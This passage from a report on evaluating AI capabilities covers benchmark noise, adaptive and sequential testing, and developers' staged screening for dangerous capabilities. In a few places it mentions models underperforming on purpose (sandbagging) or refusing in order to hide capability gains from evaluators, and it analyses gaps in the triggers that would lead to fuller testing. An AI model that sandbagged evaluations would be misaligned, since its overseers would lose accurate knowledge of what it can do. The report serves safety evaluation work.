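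For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but this needn't mean that the models were learning the subject. A model that assigns 100% probability to one random option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues didn't repeat these measurements on the two maths datasets, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the thresholds there.

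Luck in training can also produce jumps, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025). Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on an addition task, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that couldn't. The share that could rose gradually with size, but a developer who trained one model per size, as developers usually do, would probably have seen a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

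They saw a similar split on MMLU. To imitate separate training runs using less compute, they reset the final layers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters 80 times and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. With more than 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. This suggests part of the threshold in Du's results might come from learning the format. If so, asking the same questions another way could reveal the knowledge earlier.

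Whether all-or-nothing scoring explains sudden gains remains open. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of such scoring but finds abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. The evidence for Schaeffer's explanation is so far strongest for answers or tasks with many parts, where better scoring can reveal earlier progress. But in some cases a skill stays at chance under every measure tried, so rescoring would not have given a warning.

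### Likelihood as a signal during training

Early in training, when models still fail most hard tasks, developers want to know whether a change is helping. One option is to measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of whether it produces that answer. This works even when a model never succeeds, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a known correct answer. It is less useful for agent tasks with many acceptable solutions.

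The probability of the right answer can rise without bringing a model closer to ranking it above the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 2% to 4%, while that of the most likely wrong option rises from 3% to 7%. The model has become more likely to write the right answer, but the wrong option's lead has grown from 1 to 3 percentage points.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed how common this problem is. They checked how closely the results on each question followed the computing power used in training, across five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in a hard science set, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. When they measured that probability relative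 to the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't help, and accuracy followed computing power even less closely.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested which benchmarks are useful for choosing between training datasets. They used small and large models from an earlier project, each trained on one of 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as the large ones. They call the share of pairs ranked in the same order "decision accuracy"; random guessing would score 50%.

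A benchmark's signal, in their terms, is the gap between the best and worst models of similar size, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. This noise includes variation that a longer test can't remove, because the model keeps changing. The score of a model with 1 billion parameters varied by 1.7 points on the same hard science questions over its last 30 checkpoints.

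The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. The table compares each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a likelihood measure equal to the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy is for using models with 150 million parameters to predict how those with 1 billion rank.

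| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, likelihood | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
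| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Scoring by likelihood improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. It helped most on maths and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. On the two maths benchmarks, decisions based on the usual score were no more accurate than chance. Likelihood helped little on MMLU and not at all on PIQA.

These figures probably overstate how well likelihood predicts success on the task. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy so that the same measure ranks both the small and the large models. A decision accuracy of 90% on Minerva MATH therefore means that likelihood in small models predicted likelihood in large ones, but not necessarily which large model would solve more problems. Likelihood also made some forecasts worse. When the researchers used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter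 model, using likelihood raised the error on SQuAD, a reading test, from 7.6% to 27.8%, though it reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks.

Averaging several checkpoints reduces the noise with little extra compute. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, scored by likelihood, it raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when the smallest models were used to predict the order of the largest. Averaging checkpoints also made it easier to tell partway through training which of two models would finish ahead.

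Cutting noisy questions can also help. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Many of the noisiest subjects seem to contain mistakes. Of 20 subjects in which earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

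## What does testing cost, and when can a test stop early?

Catching a small gain usually takes more items, more attempts or longer tasks, and each costs a different amount. Some costs arise only once, such as writing the items and timing human experts on them, while others recur with every new model. How long the testing takes also matters, because a result that arrives after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

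### Where the money goes

Model calls used to be expensive even for simple questions. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reported that running HELM, a broad collection of language tests, could cost more than $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time for a single model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, so the cost of a 200-question run fell from about $60 to 8 cents.

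That fall mostly helps people who want to match an old score with a newer, cheaper model. A developer looking for early gains has to run its strongest model, often on harder tasks and many times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite with 200 tasks of 1,000 items each. Running every item five times takes a million model calls.

Running an agent on a task costs far more than asking a model a question. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 runs on a public agent leaderboard at about $46,000, an average of $190 per run. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Tasks are also getting longer, and METR's latest suite includes some that take people weeks. Because prices change often, *AstaBench* (2025) calculates every agent's cost from one frozen price list. *Holistic Agent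 Leaderboard* (2025) lists cost next to accuracy.

Cheaper model calls don't make every battery cheap, because some also need human time, which doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. Suppose a developer wants human baselines for 30 tasks that take 40 hours each. Paying three experts per task $100 an hour would cost $360,000. ASecond example is a trial to see whether a model raises novices' success rate on a 40-hour laboratory exercise from 10% to 30%. By the formula for separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting that rise takes about 59 people in each group. Paying both groups $50 an hour would cost $236,000 for their time alone. The wages and hours in both examples are invented.

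| Cost | When it arises | Does stopping early reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking items | Once, plus repairs and replacements | No |
| Human baselines | Once per task | No |
| Model calls and agent runs | For every model | Yes |
| Expert grading | For every model | Yes, if experts grade in batches |
| Human trials | For every model that needs one | Yes, if participants start in stages |
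| Elapsed time | For every model | Often, but pauses between batches add some back |

### Choosing each question from the previous answers

An evaluator can save model calls by skipping questions that are too easy or too hard for the model at hand. Computerised adaptive testing, which comes from human exams, does this during the test. It needs IRT estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination from earlier models, and then works as a loop:

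1. Start with a guess at the new model's ability, such as the average of the earlier models.
2. Pick the unused question that gives the most information at that ability.
3. Score the answer and re-estimate the ability.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose every question has a discrimination of 2, and earlier models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first question has a difficulty of 0. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises to about 0.5, so the next question has a difficulty of 0.5. If it fails the second question, the estimate drops to about 0.2. These changes get smaller as the model answers more questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks.

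Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this approach on models still in training. They fitted IRT to the results of 102 earlier models on six benchmarks, then tested six other open models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To measure noise, they divided the total size of a score's rises and falls between checkpoints by the score's net change. This ratio is about 1 for a steady climb. They also measured the correlation between the scores and the order of the checkpoints, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scored higher.

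| Questions | Noise: random questions, accuracy | Noise: random questions, IRT ability | Noise: adaptive questions, IRT ability | Correlation with training order: random questions, accuracy | Correlation with training order: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

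Fifty adaptively chosen questions tracked training better than 500 random ones. Most of the reduction in noise came from how the questions were chosen. Scoring with item response theory (IRT) helped much less on its own, and not at all with 500 questions. IRT scoring mattered more for predicting how a model would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100-question test drawn from MMLU, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

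The clearest case of an early gain was OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. During the last 30% of training, its estimated ability on 500 adaptive questions kept rising, while its accuracy on 500 random questions showed no consistent rise. More training usually helps, so the accuracy scores probably didn't reflect some real improvement, though the smoother ability curve doesn't prove that every rise was real.

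Hofmann and colleagues also stopped the test automatically once the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway. That is enough to place a model roughly, but not to detect a small gain. Two models one average gap apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 24% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that gap, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, takes nearly 16 times as much information, or roughly 300 to 1,250 equally informative questions. In practice it would take more, because the loop uses the most informative questions first.

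Adaptive testing relies on results from earlier models. As with fixed subsets, IRT can't estimate the difficulty of questions that none of those models passed, and an adaptive test will quickly reach those questions when it tests a stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item estimates regularly. Ling and colleagues add that different models get different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. A developer comparing two versions can avoid that problem by giving the new version the same questions as the old one.

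### Why checking early causes false alarms

An evaluator can also save items by stopping once the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after each batch and stopping when it shows a gain raises the false-alarm rate. Even if two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them drifts up and down as results arrive, and each check is another chance for it to look significant. With no limit on the number of items, the difference would eventually cross the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors even though neither version is better.

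Stuart Pocock, a medical statistician, proposed a simple correction in 1977. The evaluator decides in advance how many evenly spaced checks to make, then uses the same stricter threshold at each one. The last column of the table shows how much this correction increases the maximum number of items needed to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same gain.

| Number of checks | False-alarm rate with the usual threshold | Pocock's threshold, in standard errors | Increase in maximum length |
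|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 | 30% |

The test usually ends before its maximum length if the gain is large. For example, a test with five checks and enough items for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain has a 64% chance of stopping at the first check if the true gain is 4 points. That chance falls to 15% if the gain is 2 points and to about 4% if it is 1 point.

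Developers can also stop a test when a score's confidence interval is narrow enough, when the score is clearly above or below a fixed threshold, or when a worthwhile gain has become unlikely. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less risky than stopping when the difference between models is statistically significant, because the interval's width depends very little on which model is ahead.

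### Checking after every item

Pocock's method requires a fixed schedule of checks, but a newer family of methods allows a check after every result. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who stops and reports a change only when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

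For example, the gambler might bet only on items where two versions disagree, staking a fifth of the money on the newer version each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The best stake depends on how often the newer version really wins. If it wins 80% of disagreements, a gambler who stakes the best amount reaches $20 after about 16 of them on average. In the earlier example of models at 60% and 62%, the newer one wins about 54% of disagreements, and reaching $20 takes about 850 of them, or some 3,600 shared items. Even that assumes the gambler knew the size of the gain in advance.

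The same approach can reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a test that combines predictions with real labels for a sample of prompts, and stops when the gambler's wealth reaches the limit. If a prompt comes up twice, the evaluator reuses its label instead of paying for another.

For a single model's score, the equivalent is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, updated as the test runs, that all contain the true score with, say, 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only if the test's length is fixed beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to narrow these intervals faster by using earlier models' answers to pick the next question. In their simulations, no selection rule was best in every case,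 and random selection was often competitive.

They give two reasons. First, predictions from earlier models are less accurate for a new model that differs from them, so the intervals shrink more slowly. Second, if a rule rarely picks certain questions, each answer to one of them must be weighted heavily, so the gambler must make smaller bets. The simulations used invented benchmarks, but their results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues on real benchmarks, where random samples were hard to beat for models stronger than every earlier model.

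### Large savings for large gaps

The number of items needed to detect a gain grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain's size. In the earlier example with shared items, detecting a 2-point gain took about 4,700 items. A 10-point gain would take about 180, and a 1-point gain about 18,700. A stopping rule can save an evaluator from running 4,700 items when 180 would be enough, but detecting a 1-point gain would still take many items.

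In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. They used Pocock's method to compare 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, the test usually skipped at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used all of the roughly 14,400 questions, and it never separated about 24% of pairs.

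A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test. The comparison is uneven, because the sequential test could use up to 12 times as many questions. The main advantage of the sequential test is that a developer doesn't have to guess the gap between a pair before choosing a test length.

A developer who only needs a rough score can save a great deal:

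| Precision of a single model's score | Share of questions needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | 30% |
| ±1.5 points | About 50% |

Arviv and colleagues also tried stopping the test and calling two models equivalent once the difference between them was clearly smaller than 2 points. This saved many questions on the closest pairs. The rule suits a company that won't replace a working model for a trivial improvement, but it is wrong for detecting early gains because it treats a real 1.5-point gain as no gain. In another trial, they looked for an improvement of at least 2 points between models from the top 15, and stopped when they found one or when one seemed unlikely. This still used 63% of the questions on average.

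Flash-HELM, an earlier method from Perlitz and colleagues, saved even more by accepting less precise rankings for weak models. It tests a new model with a sample size of 20, then 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the maximum, and estimates the model's rank each time. It stops when the model clearly ranks too low to justify a larger sample. For example, if a model ranks 30th after the first round and that rank could be off by six places, the model is unlikely to be better than 24th. The method distinguishes only loosely among models ranked 20th or lower, so it stops testing after that round. On seven models not used to design it, the method produced ranks close to the full results with up to 200 times less computing.

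The method saved the least computing on the best models because it keeps testing any model that might be near the top. Even with the full benchmark, neighbouring models often swapped ranks when the researchers drew different samples of the same size. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computing was enough to keep such swaps below 5%.

### Stopping before a rare success

A narrow interval can be misleading when a model almost always fails. After about 80 failures in a row, a simple 97% Bayesian interval for the success rate is less than 5 percentage points wide. But a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 45% chance of failing 80 times in a row.

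Pilditch, at the UK AI Security Institute, built a safeguard against this into a stopping tool called optstop. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. With the simple interval above, that would delay stopping until about 420 failures in a row, which a model with a 1% success rate would produce only about 1.5% of the time.

To test the tool, Pilditch ran about 200 items ten times each in nine settings and recorded when the tool would have stopped. The tool would have cut 57 to 97% of the runs while changing the average score by only 0.6 points out of 100. Much of this saving depends on having planned ten runs per item. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so this test didn't cover the safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately.

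The tool's default precision is also too loose for comparing similar models. If each score has a 97% interval 5 points wide, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 4.6 points. The intervals may be too narrow, since in a simulation of pass/fail items that varied in difficulty, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

### How much of an agent benchmark is enough?

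Agent tasks are expensive enough that skipping even a few can be worthwhile. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed public results as if each evaluation had stopped partway. The study compared pairs of systems, each a model together with its prompts and tools, to see how often a partial run would have led to the same conclusion as the full run. Huang and Shen (2026) extended this to more benchmarks in *ParEvalLayer*.

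Both studies use a rule that repeatedly resamples the differences between two systems on the tasks run so far. The rule allows a conclusion only if at most 5% of the resamples support the opposite conclusion and a minimum number of tasks have been run from each group, such as each software repository. Otherwise the comparison is left unresolved. The studies counted a share of tasks as sufficient if wrong conclusions in each direction stayed within 5% and no more than 25% of comparisons were unresolved. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for different sizes of lead an evaluator might want to confirm.

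| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | About 359 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | About 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | About 300 | Not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

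The software benchmarks failed because the rule left too many comparisons unresolved with a quarter of the tasks: 56% on SWE-bench Lite and 94% on SWE-bench Verified. The rule rarely reached a wrong conclusion, so reporting only the error rate would have made both partial runs look excellent.

The requirement to cover every repository probably explains part of why SWE-bench Verified needed so much more than AppWorld. When Huang relaxed it by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to confirm any lead. The size of the gaps doesn't explain the difference, since about 70% of the pairs differed by more than 10 points on both AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified.

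Requiring a larger lead can also make the problem look easier than it is. The studies tested each pair in both directions, so with a 10-point threshold, half of the comparisons checked whether the weaker system led by more than 10 points, which is easy to answer. This may be one reason SWE-bench Lite needed only 35% of its tasks at that threshold.

Even a completed benchmark may be too short to rank similar systems. With 95% of SWE-bench Lite finished, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved, although the few remaining tasks could hardly change the results. This is because the stopping rule treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set, and 300 tasks are too few to show which of two similar systems is better at software repair in general.

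Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly on tau-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but never covered the required groups. The partial run missed the lead in four of the five cases where a system actually led by more than 5 points. The test included only four systems, so the exact error rate means little. Measuring the budget in elapsed time didn't help on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where about 36% of comparisons remained unresolved after 95% of the full running time.

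The replays included only one check of each partial run. Huang and Shen warn that an evaluator who checks a live run repeatedly needs a separate correction, for the same reason that repeated ordinary significance tests need one.

*EarlyEval* (2026) instead saves money within each task by stopping an agent's run when further steps seem unlikely to change the result, based on evidence such as the reference answer and records of other agents' runs. Every task stays in the benchmark, which avoids the problem of missing groups. But a predictor trained on older agents may stop a new agent's run before it recovers from a mistake that the older agents never overcame. The evaluator would then record a failure where the full run would have shown a first success.

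## When should a short evaluation trigger a long one?

A stopping rule saves money within a battery, but a developer can save far more by skipping an expensive battery whenever the results of a cheap one suggest that nothing important has changed. Several large AI developers now test in stages this way because they release updates too often to give each one weeks of expert probing or a human trial. It is hard to choose a trigger that catches the few updates that matter without sending nearly every update on for more testing.

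### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer makes 100 updates to a model, and five of them produce a real gain in a dangerous skill. The screening battery flags 80% of the updates with real gains and 10% of the other updates. The developer runs the full battery only on flagged updates, and it confirms 95% of the real gains among them.

On average, the screen flags four real gains and 9.5 other updates, so the developer runs 13.5 full batteries instead of 100. If the two batteries' errors are unrelated, the full battery confirms 3.8 of the real gains, compared with 4.75 if the developer ran it on every update. The developer could also lower the screen's threshold so that it flags 95% of real gains and 30% of other updates.

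| Screen | Full batteries run | Real gains confirmed | Extra full batteries per extra gain confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 80% of gains, 10% of other updates) | 13.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Loose (flags 95% of gains, 30% of other updates) | 33 | 4.5 | 28 |
| None | 100 | 4.75 | 281 |

Finding the last few gains takes many more full batteries than finding the first few. The loose screen is worth using if missing a gain would be worse than running 28 more full batteries. Those extra runs are easy to justify if the full battery takes a few days of automated agent runs, but much harder to justify if it is a laboratory trial with a hundred novices.

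The strict and loose screens could be the same test with two thresholds. These percentages fit a test on which a real gain raises the score by about 2.1 standard errors, with the strict threshold set 1.3 standard errors above the old score and the loose one 0.5 above it. If a gain were half as large, the strict screen would flag it about 41% of the time and the loose one about 70%, so a developer who worries about small gains has more reason to lower the threshold.

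Screening also reduces false confirmations, which the table doesn't show. If the full battery has a false-alarm rate of 5%, running it on all 100 updates would produce about 4.75 false confirmations, as many as the real ones. Running it only on updates that pass the strict screen would produce about 0.5.

These figures apply only to gains that the batteries can detect. Suppose two of the five gains appear only when the model has better tools than the developer used in either battery. The strict screen followed by the full battery would then confirm about 2.3 gains, and running the full battery on every update would raise that only to 2.85. No choice of threshold would reveal the other two. Refusals and sandbagging can also hide gains from both stages.

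A developer can check a screen by running the full battery on some of the updates it cleared. In the example, the strict screen clears 86.5 updates, and one of them carries a real gain. Auditing ten at random would have an 11% chance of finding it. An audit also can't find a gain that both batteries miss. To reduce that risk, the second stage has to collect a different kind of evidence than the screen does, for instance by having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

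### How developers stage their tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that its members use. One of them, the relative capability assessment, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new model is weaker in every area, the developer can usually stop testing. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one that has effective safeguards, as long as the new model will get the same safeguards.

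A bottleneck assessment tests a model for specific skills whose absence, experts believe, now prevents serious harm. For example, experts may think that novices can't make a biological weapon because they can't troubleshoot laboratory work. If the model can't help them troubleshoot, the developer has some evidence that the barrier remains. If the model overcomes every barrier the experts have identified, the developer may add safeguards or move on to a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe stand-in for the steps of an attack, with and without the model.

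These assessments often overlap in practice. Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk, instead of for every model.

Some developers may also exempt training runs that use less than a certain amount of computing, unless the model has a worrying specialism such as biological sequences. Others track a few benchmarks during training and investigate any sudden jump. The Forum adds that an unexpectedly *low* score may call for more testing, because it could mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. This is useful because a low score would count as reassuring under an ordinary trigger.

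OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two main stages of testing. The first uses "scalable evaluations", automated proxy tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a level of concern. The second stage uses "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the first-stage results and decides whether to recommend a deep dive.

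This arrangement was still in place in 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, describes the same automated tests with predetermined thresholds, backed up by experts and outside evaluators.

OpenAI also screens some models before the first of its two stages. It runs the scalable evaluations on every frontier model it plans to release, but an incremental update or a distilled model (usually a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) needs them only if it shows an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. OpenAI has to measure capability somehow to notice such an increase, and the framework sets no threshold for that first measurement.

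Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute reflects both algorithms and computing power, so a fourfold increase means the new model performs as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power.

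The other trigger was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. If a model met either one, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment and decide what to do within about a month. The assessment also had to include a forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round with further training and better elicitation.

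Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy puts no number on "significantly", so the reporting schedule is now the only fixed trigger.

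### Small updates add up

A developer who compares each update only with the one before it can miss a large gain that arrives in small steps. Suppose each update raises a model's true score on the screen by 1 point, the standard error of the difference between two scores is also 1 point, and a measured rise of more than 3 points triggers the full battery. Each update then has about a 2% chance of triggering it. After ten updates, the model's true score is 10 points higher, but the chance that any of them triggered the full battery is only about 20%.

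Comparing each update with the last fully tested model solves most of this problem. In the same example, the third update has a 50% chance of triggering the full battery and the fifth has a 98% chance. But the developer needs an accurate score for the older model, because an error in that score affects every later comparison. If the older model scored 2 points too high by luck, the short battery would typically trigger the full one two updates late.

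Anthropic's 2025 rule required a new comprehensive assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold since the last one. If each update had raised effective compute by half, the total increase would have been 3.4-fold after three updates and 5.1-fold after four, so the fourth would have triggered an assessment. No update would have come close to the fourfold limit if each had been compared only with its predecessor. The rule also had a six-month limit to catch improvements that the compute measure missed.

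Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic also compares a new model with those it has already analysed, but these include any model whose risks it analysed in a system card, the document a developer publishes when it releases a model. Each new system card can therefore move the point of comparison forward, even if its analysis is much less thorough than a Risk Report, so a series of releases, each a modest improvement on the last, might never trigger a separate analysis. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report at least every six months, which limits how long this can continue but not how much the models improve in that time.

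OpenAI's rule for incremental updates doesn't specify which earlier model to compare them with. The word "unexpectedly" leaves another gap. If every version improves by about as much as forecast, no increase is unexpected, but the increases could still add up to a dangerous level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers set a performance increase or a time limit that triggers fuller testing, no matter how far from danger the model seems. These triggers protect against gradual gains better than checking only for unexpected increases.

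### How testing can fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when AI systems keep improving while the tests for them are imperfect. They place all dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and assume evaluators can rank their tests on it. The evaluators' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level any test has detected. In this framework, a test can miss a danger but never reports one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high.

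The quality of testing at each level u is a rate, r(u). If a model's true level is y and the threshold of concern is y*, the probability that the evaluators have not detected the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from y* to y. If the rate is a constant k, this is exp(−k(y − y*)). For a model two units past the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing is 37% when k is 0.5 and 2% when k is 2.

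In the main examples, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per step of AI progress, and the threshold is 5. The table uses rates of 2 and 0.5, which fit the published results. In the second row, the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The average delay includes only cases in which evaluators eventually detect the crossing.

| Where the tests work well | Average delay, rate of 2 | Chance of never detecting, rate of 2 | Average delay, rate of 0.5 | Chance of never detecting, rate of 0.5 |
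|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every level | 0.5 steps | Under 0.01% | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| Only below level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | 9% | 1.3 steps | 41% |

The delays are slightly shorter in the second row even though the tests are worse, because many late detections have become complete misses. An evaluator who looked only at how quickly past crossings were detected would wrongly conclude that these tests were better. If the threshold lies well above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% with either rate.

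Putting all the effort into severe dangers doesn't work well either. When Bova and colleagues swapped the rates, so that the tests worked well only above level 6, the average delay grew by about one step. Evaluators would also see little sign of progress before the model passed the threshold, and would have no time to prepare.

The estimated frontier, meaning the highest level of danger that evaluators think current models have reached, tends to be too low. If evaluators test only near it, their next tests will be too easy, which will make the next estimate too low as well. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the frontier, which track progress, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how long a dangerous model can go unnoticed. They also argue against delay, because evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and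 with less knowledge of the trend.

In another of their simulations, competition leads developers to invest less and less in new tests. The early tests keep giving good estimates until models outgrow them, and then the error rises quickly. A screen's good record so far may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on the next model.

These results show what could happen, but they don't measure how far behind real testing is. Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to work out detection rates from the published evaluations of METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Real dangers also don't all lie on one scale, and an AI model may become much better at hacking without improving at biology. Their model of testing has no false alarms, so it can't show where to set a screen's threshold. Its advice about balance still applies to the choice of items, so a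 screen should include some tasks well beyond the previous AI model's ability, since new models soon reach the top score on easier ones.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Developers have good reasons not to run every test on every model. OpenAI argues that advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests it can run that often. It plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests still work. When it distills or fine-tunes a model from one below its "High" capability level, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think that capability has risen significantly.

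Anthropic's original policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) reported that the latest round had finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

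The invented example supports this choice, at least if rushing makes the full battery miss enough gains. If rushing lowered its catch rate from 95% to 70%, running it on all 100 updates would confirm 3.5 gains, compared with 3.8 from the strict screen followed by 13.5 careful batteries.

Critics worry more about how much discretion the developers keep. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the framework doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

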